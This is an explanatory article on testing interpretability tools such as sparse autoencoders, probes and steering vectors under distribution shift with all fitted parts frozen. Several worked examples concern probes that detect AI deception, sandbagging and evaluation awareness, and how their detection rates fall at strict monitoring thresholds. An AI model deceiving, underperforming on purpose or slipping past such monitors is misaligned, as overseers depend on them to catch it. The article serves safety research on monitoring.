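# Testing interpretability methods under distribution shift with all components frozen

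## What is being tested, and what is a distribution shift?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. Researchers fit most of their tools to a set of examples, then rely on them for inputs that may look quite different. In a frozen test, they leave every fitted part of a tool unchanged and score it on a different kind of data to see whether it still works.

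In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for signs inside Gemma 2, a Google language model, that a question has no answer. They fitted detectors on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages, each paired with a question that the passage may or may not answer. They then ran the same detectors on yes/no questions and small equation puzzles. One yes/no question is whether season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* was the last, given news of a fifteenth. In one puzzle, n = 17 and u = 38, and the task is to find n × t, which is impossible because t has no value. The best detectors were right 85 to 90% of the time on SQuAD, but scores varied widely on the other data.

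In this example, SQuAD is the source distribution, the data on which the researchers fitted the tool. The yes/no questions and the equations are target distributions, the different data on which they scored it. A held-out test, the usual check in machine learning, would have used fresh questions from SQuAD. A "component" is any part of the tool that somebody fitted or chose using data, including easily forgotten ones such as the cut-off score above which the detector raises an alarm, or the choice of which network layer to examine.

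### Activations and the tools fitted to them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer computes an update and adds it to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Activations are all the vectors the model computes for a given input. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model, 26 layers update a residual stream of 2,304 numbers per token.

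A single entry in these vectors rarely has one clear meaning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes how individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. Most current tools therefore look for directions, which are particular combinations of many entries.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a learned set of such directions, together with a rule for deciding which of them are present. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, write it as

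h ≈ W z + b, with z sparse.

Here h is the activation vector, each column of the matrix W is one direction, z holds the amount of each direction, and b is a constant offset. "Sparse" means nearly all entries of z are zero. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and it usually has far more directions than h has entries. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 directions for Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries.

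A toy example shows how SAE training favours sparse descriptions. Let h be (1.2, 1.6), let b be zero, and let the dictionary hold the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding 1.2 of the first direction to 1.6 of the second rebuilds h exactly, and so does taking 2 units of the third alone. Standard SAE training minimises the squared rebuilding error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z. That sum is 2.8 for the first description and 2 for the second, so training favours the second, which has a single active direction. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Training fits W, b and the encoder, the small network that computes z from h. The researcher chooses the layer, the size of the dictionary, the strength of the penalty and the training text, which for Korznikov and colleagues was 500 million tokens of web pages.

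A **transcoder** uses the same equation as an SAE, but its encoder receives the input of an MLP, and W z + b has to match the MLP's output. It therefore approximates a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes the activations at one place in the network. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders with the same kind of loss as an SAE, squared error plus a sparsity penalty. The fitted parts are also the same.

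A **latent**, which many papers call a feature, is one unit of a dictionary. It has an activation value on each token (its entry in z) and a decoder direction (its column of W). Dunefsky and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that seems to respond to Polish and similar surnames, since the word pieces with the strongest direct effect on it included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

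A **probe** is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. A typical probe computes w · h + b, where h is the activation vector, and squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training fits the weights w and the offset b, but researchers can also use data to choose other parts of the probe. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) penalizes large weights in its grammaticality probes and tunes the strength of that penalty on separate development data. *LUMOS* (2026) trains one probe per layer and keeps the layer that does best on development data, so the layer is also fitted. Heindrich and colleagues built a probe from a single SAE latent by picking the one that best separated the two classes, then fitting a slope and an intercept to its activation value.

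A **circuit** is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a given task. Dunefsky and colleagues find theirs by starting from one latent late in the network, computing how much each earlier latent contributed to it on a given input, keeping the largest contributions and repeating the process from those latents. For two latents at the same token, the contribution is the earlier one's activation value times a number that depends only on the transcoder weights. Because the activation value changes with the input, which parts end up in the circuit depends on the prompts the researcher used, even with no further training.

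A **steering vector** is a direction that one adds to a model's activations to change what the model does. A common way to make one is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses this method to make probes, contrasting prompts that suggest a test with prompts that suggest real use. To steer, one adds a multiple of the vector to h at some layer. The vector, the layer and the multiple all come from the source data.

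A **written explanation** is a plain-language label for what a latent responds to. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) worked with image classifiers. For each latent, they collected the 25 training images that activated it most and asked GPT-5.5 to describe what the images had in common. This step changes no weights, but the label is still a fitted component because different images could have led to a different label.

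### Faithfulness and AUROC

An explanation can be easy to read but wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model's actual computation, by a stated measure. For a transcoder, Dunefsky and colleagues measure the model's average error at predicting the next token, replace the real MLP with the transcoder, and measure again. If the error rose from 3.0 to 3.1 (made-up numbers), the loss of faithfulness would be 0.1. Researchers can also switch off the latents that supposedly matter and measure how much the output changes. These measures have no common unit, so a faithfulness score means very little unless the measure is stated.

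Detectors and probes need a different kind of score. A common one is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for unanswerable questions gives two unanswerable questions the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two answerable ones 0.6 and 0.2. That makes four pairs of one positive and one negative:

| Unanswerable | Answerable | Right order? |
|---|---|---|
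| 0.9 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a tied pair counts as half. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots hits against false alarms at every possible cut-off, but you can calculate the area without drawing the curve. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide to clinical diagnosis, credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that the area is equivalent to a Wilcoxon rank statistic, which amounts to counting pairs as above.

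AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold, but it therefore doesn't show whether a fixed threshold still works. If all four scores were halved, their order would stay the same and the AUROC would still be 0.75, but a detector that raises an alarm above 0.5 would never raise one.

When the property is a quantity, researchers often use R² instead, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. R² has no lower limit, so a probe that extrapolates badly can have an enormously negative score. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of robot-control models, uses probes to predict the positions of an object and of the robot's wrist, and reports any R² below −1 as −1 for this reason.

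### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution is, loosely, a supply of examples together with how often each kind of example appears. A distribution shift is a difference between the source distribution p_S(x, y) and the target distribution p_T(x, y), where x is the input and y is its label.

Training and test data can differ in ways that no tool could handle. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a hypothetical case in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. A classifier trained before the swap would get everything backwards, and nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. Any claim about robustness therefore has to specify what changed and what did not.

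In **covariate shift**, the input distribution p(x) changes but the labelling rule p(y | x) stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of an app that detects COVID-19 from the sound of coughing. After its release, people record their coughs on different phone microphones, so the recordings sound different, but what counts as having COVID-19 does not change.

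Concept shift is a **change in the meaning of the label**, so the same input has a different correct answer. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where the same glass of cola is called "soda" in one state and "pop" in another.

A **change in the model itself** matters for interpretability tools in particular, because they take the model's activations as their input. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, can make the same text produce different activations. A hospital faces a similar problem when it replaces its blood analyser with another make. The patients and diseases are the same, but the new machine gives slightly different readings, so the cut-offs that doctors worked out on the old one may no longer be right.

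Another kind of shift is label shift, where only the proportions of the labels change. For example, more patients have flu in winter, but the symptoms of flu stay the same. Label shift affects AUROC relatively little, because AUROC compares positives with negatives and does not depend on how many there are of each. It can still change a detector's accuracy at a fixed cut-off.

In practice, a test set can change both the inputs and the meaning of the label. The answerability data include questions about people's ages where the passage gives no age. The questions labeled "answerable" name a famous actor, and those labeled "unanswerable" name a made-up person. On SQuAD, "answerable" meant that the passage contained the answer, but here it means something closer to "the model has probably heard of this person". A low score on these questions could come from the new inputs, the new meaning of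 the label, or both.

The type of shift also depends on what one counts as the input. A change that is covariate shift in the text can be concept shift in the activations, which are the probe's only input. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that moving all examples in one direction can be enough to cause concept shift. Suppose a new prompt style adds the same vector to every activation. The rule for labelling texts has not changed, but an activation vector that used to correspond to answerable questions may now correspond to unanswerable ones.

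### Two other uses of "frozen"

In a frozen test, the interpretability tool stays fixed after fitting. The language model normally stays fixed too, unless the shift being studied is a change in the model itself. Papers often use "frozen" to mean something else.

Most often, "frozen" describes a language model that stays fixed while researchers train a new probe on it. In *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026), the model is MedGemma-27B and the new probe sorts hospital admissions into seven groups of diagnoses. *Lost in State Space* (2026) uses the same setup with a small model, Mamba-130M, and slightly larger classifiers. This is a sensible way to find out what information the activations contain, but it cannot show whether an old probe would have worked on the new data, because there is no old probe. Karmacharya and colleagues use the word in both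 senses. They train SAEs on a frozen image classifier, then freeze the SAEs and run them on unfamiliar images. Only the second freeze is the kind a frozen test requires.

Korznikov and colleagues call an SAE "frozen" when either its directions or its encoder weights keep their random starting values while training adjusts the rest. These SAEs serve as a baseline for judging ordinary ones. The frozen parts are never trained, so they carry nothing over from source data to target data.

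## How is a frozen test run, step by step?

A frozen test needs little computing but careful bookkeeping, because its result is only meaningful if nobody adjusted the tool after seeing the target data. The steps are:

1. State the claim and the score that will decide it.
2. List every component of the tool.
3. Record the data on which each component was fitted or chosen.
4. Fix all of them.
5. Choose the target distributions.
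6. Score the tool once on each target.
7. Compare the result with a held-out score, a simple baseline and a target-fitted reference.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports a test of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Yoo and Skapars trained a linear probe to tell deceptive responses from honest ones in role-play scenarios. They then scored it on two sets of insider-trading scenarios and on sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging.

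The first step is to state the claim being tested, because it determines which score to use. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks deceptive responses above honest ones, but a claim that the probe catches most deceptive responses with few false alarms requires a hit rate at a fixed threshold.

The claim should also specify the property precisely enough that the data can rule out simpler explanations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built probes for sycophancy, which in their data means agreeing with a user's false belief. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the model agrees with a user who is right. A probe that only detects agreement would misclassify those examples, so a good score on such data is evidence that the probe detects agreement with false beliefs in particular.

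### Which parts must stay fixed?

The table lists the components of a made-up detector for unanswerable questions, similar to the one Heindrich and colleagues built from a single SAE latent. The made-up detector's target distribution is the small equation puzzles.

| Component | Fitted or chosen on | Are equation puzzles new to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Its developer's training text | Probably not |
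| Dictionary and its encoder | Web pages | Partly |
| Written label of the latent | Web passages that activate it most | Partly |
| Layer and token position | SQuAD | Yes |
| Normalisation statistics | SQuAD | Yes |
| Choice of latent | SQuAD | Yes |
| Probe weights | SQuAD | Yes |
| Threshold | SQuAD | Yes |
| Prompt of the judge model | A sample of SQuAD answers | Yes |

Fixing the language model requires recording its exact version as well as its name, since the files behind a public name can change. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested 16 public models without recording exact versions, and they warn that a rerun may not reproduce their results bit for bit. The record should also include numerical precision. Bajwa and Poesio ran their model in 8-bit precision, which stores its numbers more coarsely, and fitted their probes to that version's activations.

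Normalisation statistics are easy to overlook because software often computes them automatically. Before training a probe, researchers commonly rescale each entry of the activation vector by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The means and standard deviations come from the source data, so they are as much a part of the probe as its weights. Yoo and Skapars apply the source values to all their targets, and Bajwa and Poesio reuse the training values on new samples.

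The rule for choosing token positions should mean the same thing on every dataset. Chat models wrap each message in formatting tokens, which Bajwa and Poesio excluded before averaging. These tokens made up 53% of a training example in their data on high-stakes conversations. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, points out that "the third token from the end" is a different kind of token in Llama than in Gemma because the two models format conversations differently. "The last token of the user's message" is therefore a safer rule.

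A judge model is another language model that supplies or grades the answers. Yoo and Skapars had GPT-4o label each response honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and they dropped the ambiguous ones. With a stricter prompt, they might have dropped different responses, which would change the AUROC even with the same probe. The prompt, the judge's version and the rule for ambiguous cases therefore have to stay the same across source and target.

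### Out of distribution for which component?

As the right-hand column of the table shows, data can be out of distribution for one component but not for another, so the term needs to specify the component. The web pages used to train an SAE probably include some equations, but the probe built on that SAE was trained only on SQuAD. If the detector works on equation puzzles, this is evidence that the choice of latent, the probe weights and the threshold carry over, but only weak evidence that the dictionary can handle unfamiliar text.

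To test the dictionary itself, the target text must differ from the text the dictionary was trained on. Lim and colleagues used financial filings, which differ from general web text in vocabulary and structure. They also used web pages collected after each language model's training data ended, so the pages were new to the model too, at least by date. But recent web pages look a lot like older ones, so this is probably a mild shift for most components.

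The record is harder to complete for public SAEs, because the person running the test often did not train the dictionary and may not know exactly what text it was trained on. In that case it is better to write "unknown" in the table than to call the target out of distribution for the whole tool.

### Choosing the targets

If a method is claimed to work despite some change in the data, the target should differ from the source in that respect. *Rift* (2026) shows how a target can be too easy. It reports a deception probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, trained on lies about one subject and tested on lies about another. All six transfers between subjects gave a perfect AUROC of 1.000. But the prompts for every subject followed the same template, so a probe that had learned the template would do just as well. The paper names a stricter test, which is to train on one format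 of deception and test on another.

Changing one thing at a time makes the result easier to interpret. In the task of Ravulapalli and colleagues, a model reads a prompt that pairs eight entities with eight actions and includes some filler, then has to name the action that belongs to one of the entities. They fitted a probe to read the right action from the activations and flagged the model's answer as suspect when the probe disagreed. Then they froze the probe and separately changed the vocabulary, the filler text and the amount of filler. Under each change, the frozen detector separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did on all six models in this test, with an average advantage of 0.100 in AUROC. With two changes at once, the detector still did better than confidence on five models but did worse on the sixth.

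These are small shifts within one artificial task, so they support a claim about that task. Someone with many datasets can cover a wider range of shifts with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which leaves each dataset out of the fitting in turn and uses it as the target.

Researchers also need to set a minimum sample size in advance, so that they don't keep a tiny target because its results happen to look good. Because Bajwa and Poesio's smallest deception target has 54 examples, they added a second one with 742. Ravulapalli and colleagues decided beforehand not to report a probe's accuracy on a model's errors if they expected fewer than 30 errors in the test data. With 30 cases and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, so smaller samples would provide very little information.

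### What should the score be compared with?

An AUROC of 0.61 on sandbagging looks poor, but the number alone does not reveal what went wrong.

The **held-out score** shows whether the tool worked on its source distribution. If a probe scores 0.62 on fresh source examples and 0.61 on the target, the shift barely lowered its score, and the probe was already weak on the source distribution.

A **simple baseline** shows whether the tool is worth using on the target. The right baseline depends on the claim. For a detector of wrong answers, it can be the model's own confidence, as above. For a probe on SAE latents, it can be ordinary logistic regression on the activations, which *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used for its eight shifted datasets. For the dictionary itself, it can be one of the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues. At predicting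 properties from a single latent, the best of these SAEs came within 2% of a fully trained one in one comparison and within 4% in another, so a decent score from one latent is weak evidence that the dictionary learned anything. The baseline has to be frozen too, since fitting it on target data would give it an unfair advantage.

A **target-fitted reference** is the same method fitted on target data and scored on target examples left out of that fit. It shows how well the method could have done there. Yoo and Skapars trained reference probes by cross-validation. They split the target data into five parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four. On sandbagging, the reference scored 0.869 and the frozen probe scored 0.606. On both insider-trading sets, the reference exceeded 0.93. The activations therefore contained a usable signal, and the frozen probe had learned a direction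 that missed much of it. If the reference had also scored about 0.6, the more likely explanation would have been that this layer holds little linearly readable information about sandbagging, or that the labels are unreliable.

A reference score only tests the refitted components. Yoo and Skapars refitted the probe weights but kept the layer, the normalisation and a set of 100 directions computed from source data, so another layer might have given a higher reference score. Refitting components one at a time can help locate a failure, but each refit produces a new tool, and its score is not a result of the frozen test.

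The retrained reference does not always score higher than the frozen component. Lim and colleagues compared an unadapted GPT-2 transcoder, which they call "Fixed", with one retrained on prompts designed to induce hallucinations. The retrained transcoder scored lower on a measure of faithfulness (0.521 against 0.735).

An experiment by Jayabahu shows how a refit can mislead. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model is supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu fitted probes for the true bit on ally conversations and tested them on rival ones, under different wordings of the system prompt. For one wording, a probe refitted on that wording's ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.080 on the rival ones, while a probe frozen from a different wording had 0.986. Both scored perfectly on held-out ally conversations. The refitted probe's training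 data included the new wording but no rival conversations, so the probe was not a target-fitted reference for them.

Jayabahu recommends reporting frozen and refitted probes side by side, and does not claim that freezing always gives the better measurement. In another comparison, where the model had to infer the bit from two quantities, frozen probes fell to 0.282 while refitted ones reached 1.000. The two were scored on different subsets, but sampling is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

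### Why the threshold is a component

In a hypothetical case, a probe gives positive examples an average score of +1 and negative ones an average of −1. Within each class the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, and the probe raises an alarm when a score is above 0. Each class average is two standard deviations from the threshold, so the probe is right on 97.7% of each class.

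Suppose the target distribution adds 0.8 to every score, perhaps because its prompts have a different style. The averages become +1.8 and −0.2. Nearly all positives still score above 0, but the negatives' average is now only 0.4 standard deviations below it, so 34.5% of them raise an alarm. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, falls to about 83%.

| | Source, threshold 0 | Target, threshold 0 | Target, threshold 0.8 |
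|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Positives detected | 97.7% | over 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Negatives that raise an alarm | 2.3% | 34.5% | 2.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 97.7% | 82.8% | 97.7% |

The difference between a positive score and a negative one averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71, so it is above zero with probability 0.998. The added 0.8 cancels out of this difference, so the AUROC doesn't change.

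The 83% figure can understate the practical problem. On 10,000 inputs with 100 positives, the detector would raise about 225 false alarms under source conditions and about 3,400 under target conditions. Moving the threshold to 0.8 would fix this completely, but choosing that value requires target data. The threshold is therefore a component to freeze, like the probe weights, and a frozen test of a detector should report both AUROC and performance at the source threshold.

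Bajwa and Poesio report only AUROC because, they argue, no threshold is comparable between source and shifted data, or between their two ways of building a probe. AUROC is a sensible choice for comparing the quality of directions. But a probe used as an alarm needs a threshold, so a test for that use should measure how well a threshold set on source data works on shifted data.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many positive cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the positive cases at a threshold set for 2% false alarms on neutral turns, and only 18.9% at a threshold set for 1%. A small drop in AUROC can also hide a larger drop in detection rate at the strict thresholds that monitoring needs. When *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) added typos to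 prompts, a probe's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.9925, but its detection rate at 1% false alarms fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

### How target data leaks in

A leak occurs whenever target data influences a component that was supposed to be frozen. Most leaks come from choices that people do not think of as training.

Choosing the layer based on test results is a common mistake. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares probes at two depths of a model, about 20% and 66% of the way through. In its results, the deeper layer was better on datasets of lies the model tells about itself, and the earlier one was better on lies told under pressure from harmful requests. Reporting the better depth for each dataset would give a higher average than any single probe could achieve.

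Even if all layers were equally good, picking the best would inflate the score. Suppose 30 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.70 on the target, and each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation 0.03. The highest of the 30 measured scores would average about 0.76. Real layers make similar errors on the same examples, so the inflation is usually smaller, but some remains.

Ravulapalli and colleagues avoid this within their source data by splitting 600 trials into three parts. They fit a probe at every layer on the first part, use the second to choose the layer, and report results on the third. The choice of layer is quite noisy, changing between random seeds on 10 of their 16 models.

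Source data may also give almost no guidance on which layer to use. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), which covers four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, source AUROC was above 0.996 at every layer past 30% of the depth. In such a tie, fixing a rule beforehand, such as always using the middle layer, or reporting every layer without picking a best one is better than choosing by target scores. The paper does use one stated rule, which excludes the first 30% of layers because a probe there might simply be reading the system prompt.

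Choosing a latent by its target score is riskier because a dictionary offers so many candidates. The SAEs that Heindrich and colleagues used have about 131,000 latents. The researchers found latents that worked well on the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrity questions, but the search on SQuAD had not picked them. This is evidence that the dictionary contains something useful for each dataset, but it doesn't show that a user with only SQuAD could have found it, and a frozen test measures what that user would get.

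Kantamneni and colleagues warn against the same mistake when researchers train probes on many SAEs and keep the one with the best test score. They usually choose by validation score instead. Under distribution shift, validation data from the source no longer resembles the test data, so they use one SAE fixed in advance, chosen partly because descriptions of its latents were already public. Test data still had some influence on their procedure, because they had narrowed down the SAE settings by average test score over 113 datasets. This probably matters little for any one dataset, since they used the scores only to choose broad settings.

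Normalising with target statistics can completely hide a failure. In the threshold example, suppose the researcher subtracts the average score of the target data before applying the threshold. If half the target examples are positive, the average is 0.8, so the subtraction undoes the shift and balanced accuracy returns to 97.7%. A user who ran the original detector would still get 83%. The correction also depends on the mix of classes. If 1% of the examples are positive, the average is −0.18, so subtracting it raises scores by another 0.18 and nearly half the negatives exceed the threshold.

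Recomputing statistics is a form of adaptation, though it seems harmless, perhaps because it needs no labels. *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation* (2026), a work on image recognition, classes it this way, along with retuning the strength of sparsity on unlabelled corrupted images. Adaptation can be a good way to deploy a tool, but its scores belong in a separate column, as do scores from a threshold tuned on each dataset.

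A judge model's prompt can leak information about the target. To explain why their SAE probes did poorly under shift, Kantamneni and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to rank latents by relevance and told it what the shift was, so that it could mark down latents likely to fail. This is useful for diagnosis, but the choice of latents is no longer frozen. Yoo and Skapars also used a judge to pick directions that might transfer, but they gave it only source examples, so the resulting probe still counts as frozen. They contrast this with a search that picks directions by their target score, and call that search's result an upper bound.

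Reusing a target is the slowest form of leakage. A researcher who scores a probe on a target, changes the probe, and scores it again has, after twenty rounds, fitted the probe to that target without training on it, so the target has become a validation set. Inherited choices can have the same effect. Yoo and Skapars took layer 15 from earlier work, where it had the best AUROC across domains. If that work used any of the same targets, those targets had already influenced the choice of layer.

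If some evaluation data was used to choose a component, disclosing which data limits the damage because readers can tell which results are affected. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports a search for the best deception probe over ten evaluation datasets, with 50 examples from each of three of them set aside to make the choice. The remaining examples in those three datasets come from distributions already used to choose the probe, so the other seven datasets give a cleaner test.

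Using separate sets of targets for development and for the final score is even cleaner. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) chose layer 33, logistic regression and averaging over tokens based on how well probes transferred among its own datasets. It also tested probes on insider-trading, sandbagging and role-play scenarios from earlier work. Researchers can then tune for transfer as much as they like, provided they don't use the final targets until the end.

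## What does it measure that a held-out test does not?

A frozen test estimates how often a tool would be wrong on a target distribution, while a held-out test estimates this for further examples from the tool's source distribution. The mathematical guarantee that comes with the held-out estimate covers only the source.

### The guarantee behind a held-out score

Suppose a probe is wrong on a fraction ε_S of all source examples, and a researcher measures its error on n fresh ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the measured error m is likely to be from the true one:

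P(|m − ε_S| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). For n = 1,000 this is 0.043, so in at least 95% of such tests the measured error is within 4.3 percentage points of the true error. With 10,000 examples the margin falls to 1.4 points, and with 100 it grows to 13.6. The inequality holds for any probe and any kind of data, provided that the researcher fixes the probe before seeing the test examples and that those examples are independent draws from the source distribution.

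A held-out test's guarantee no longer holds when the examples come from a different distribution. For example, a hypothetical probe is wrong on 1% of prompts in plain prose and 40% of prompts that contain a table. If 2% of source prompts contain tables, the source error is about 1.8%, and a held-out test will give a figure close to that. If 60% of target prompts contain tables, the target error is 24.4%, even though the probe's output on any given prompt is unchanged.

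A careful researcher could have spotted this problem by looking at the few source tables separately. But if the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, the researcher has no source examples of them to check. Two labelling rules can agree on every source example and disagree on every target example, so the same probe could have a target error of 0% under one rule and 100% under the other. It is therefore impossible to bound the error under distribution shift without making assumptions, as Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*.

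### Can theory replace the test?

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a well-known bound on the target error. Leaving aside a correction for finite samples, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here h is the fitted classifier, such as a probe, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its source and target errors. The other two terms depend on H, the set of all classifiers of the same kind, for example every linear probe on one layer.

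The divergence d(S, T) uses the classifiers in H to measure how much the source and target inputs differ. Two classifiers may disagree more often on one distribution than on the other, and d(S, T) is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate across all pairs in H. Estimating it requires inputs from both distributions but no labels.

The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. If no single probe can do well on both distributions, λ is large, and a low source error is no reason to expect a low target error.

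The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates to ½ d(S, T) gives the bound. For example, with a source error of 2%, a half-divergence of 10% and a λ of 4%, the target error is at most 16%.

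Real values are rarely this favourable. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a simpler divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier misclassifies 5% of each, half the simpler divergence is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05, or 0.9. For linear probes, the divergence in the bound is at least as large, so the bound on the probe's error would be above 90%. With perfect separation, the bound would be at least 100%, which no probe's error can exceed anyway.

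Activations from different datasets seem easy to tell apart. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a linear classifier to identify which of more than a dozen datasets a prompt came from, using only the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time.

The correction for finite samples is even less helpful. It equals 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m), where m is the number of inputs from each distribution, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers in H are. Linear probes on 4,096 numbers have a VC dimension of 4,097. With m = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the correction is about 11, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 260 million inputs from each distribution.

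Estimating λ requires target labels, and anyone who has enough of those can score the probe directly. Good target performance from a reference fitted to the target isn't enough to determine λ, because the reference might do badly on the source.

Later bounds have similar problems. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, list 25 of them and note that none of the original papers computed the value of its whole bound. They computed four of the bounds for neural networks that classified handwritten digits and chest X-rays. All four initially exceeded 100%, although the conditions were favourable: the labelling rule stayed the same and the source covered every kind of target image. Some became informative when they used part of the training data to tighten them, but the result then applied only to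 the average over a family of similar networks.

Rosenfeld and Garg obtain a tighter bound by considering one pair of classifiers instead of all pairs. They keep the fitted classifier and search for a second one, the "critic", that agrees with it on the source and disagrees with it as much as possible on the target. They assume that the classifier's error rises from source to target by no more under the true labels than it would under the critic's labels. With 10,000 examples from each distribution, their sample correction is only 2.7 points. The bound held in almost every case on their image benchmarks, including some where accuracy fell by 70 points. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) adds that the bound's accuracy depends critically on how well the search estimates the disagreement. A bound like this may be a useful warning when there are no target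 labels, but it can't replace a test, because nobody can fully check an assumption about the target labels without having them.

### The dataset as the unit of replication

Scoring a tool on one target gives one observation of how it performs on new data. More examples from that target make the observation more precise, but they give little information about how the tool will perform on the next target.

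Suppose a researcher freezes a probe and scores it on eight targets with 1,000 examples each:

| Target | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 95% | 92% | 88% | 81% | 74% | 62% | 51% |

The probe's average accuracy is 80%. If the researcher pools all 8,000 examples and treats them as independent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 8,000), or 0.45 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 79.1% to 80.9%. This is a reasonable interval for that average on these eight targets.

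For targets in general, the sample is eight accuracies, one per target. Their standard deviation is 16.6 points, so the standard error of their average is 16.6/√8, or 5.9 points. With only eight values, the multiplier is 2.36 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives an interval from 66% to 94%, about 16 times as wide as the pooled one. Collecting ten times as many examples from each target would narrow the pooled interval to about 0.3 points on either side of 80%, but would hardly change the interval for targets in general, because nearly all the spread comes from real differences between targets. The 8,000 examples estimate the average over targets about as precisely as 47 examples that each came from a different target.

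Predicting the accuracy on a ninth target is even harder. The same calculation gives a range from 38% to 100%, so the researcher has learned almost nothing about how accurate the probe will be on any particular new dataset.

With fewer targets, the interval can be too wide to be useful. For Yoo and Skapars's deception probe, an interval over the three target AUROCs would run from 0.39 to above 1. Two of those targets are also variants of the same insider-trading scenario. The three scores show that the probe's performance varies a lot, but they don't give a usable estimate of how well it transfers on average.

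These intervals also depend on the targets being a random sample of the data people will use the tool on. Researchers usually test on whatever public datasets exist, so the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate.

### How different should the test data be?

The usual designs can be arranged by how much changes between fitting and testing:

| Design | What fitting and test data share | What is new in the test data |
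|---|---|---|
| Random split | Dataset, templates, names | Individual examples |
| Split by template or entity | Dataset, task, labelling method | Wording, or people and places |
| Held-out dataset | Task, often language and broad topic | Origin of the text, formatting, labelling method |
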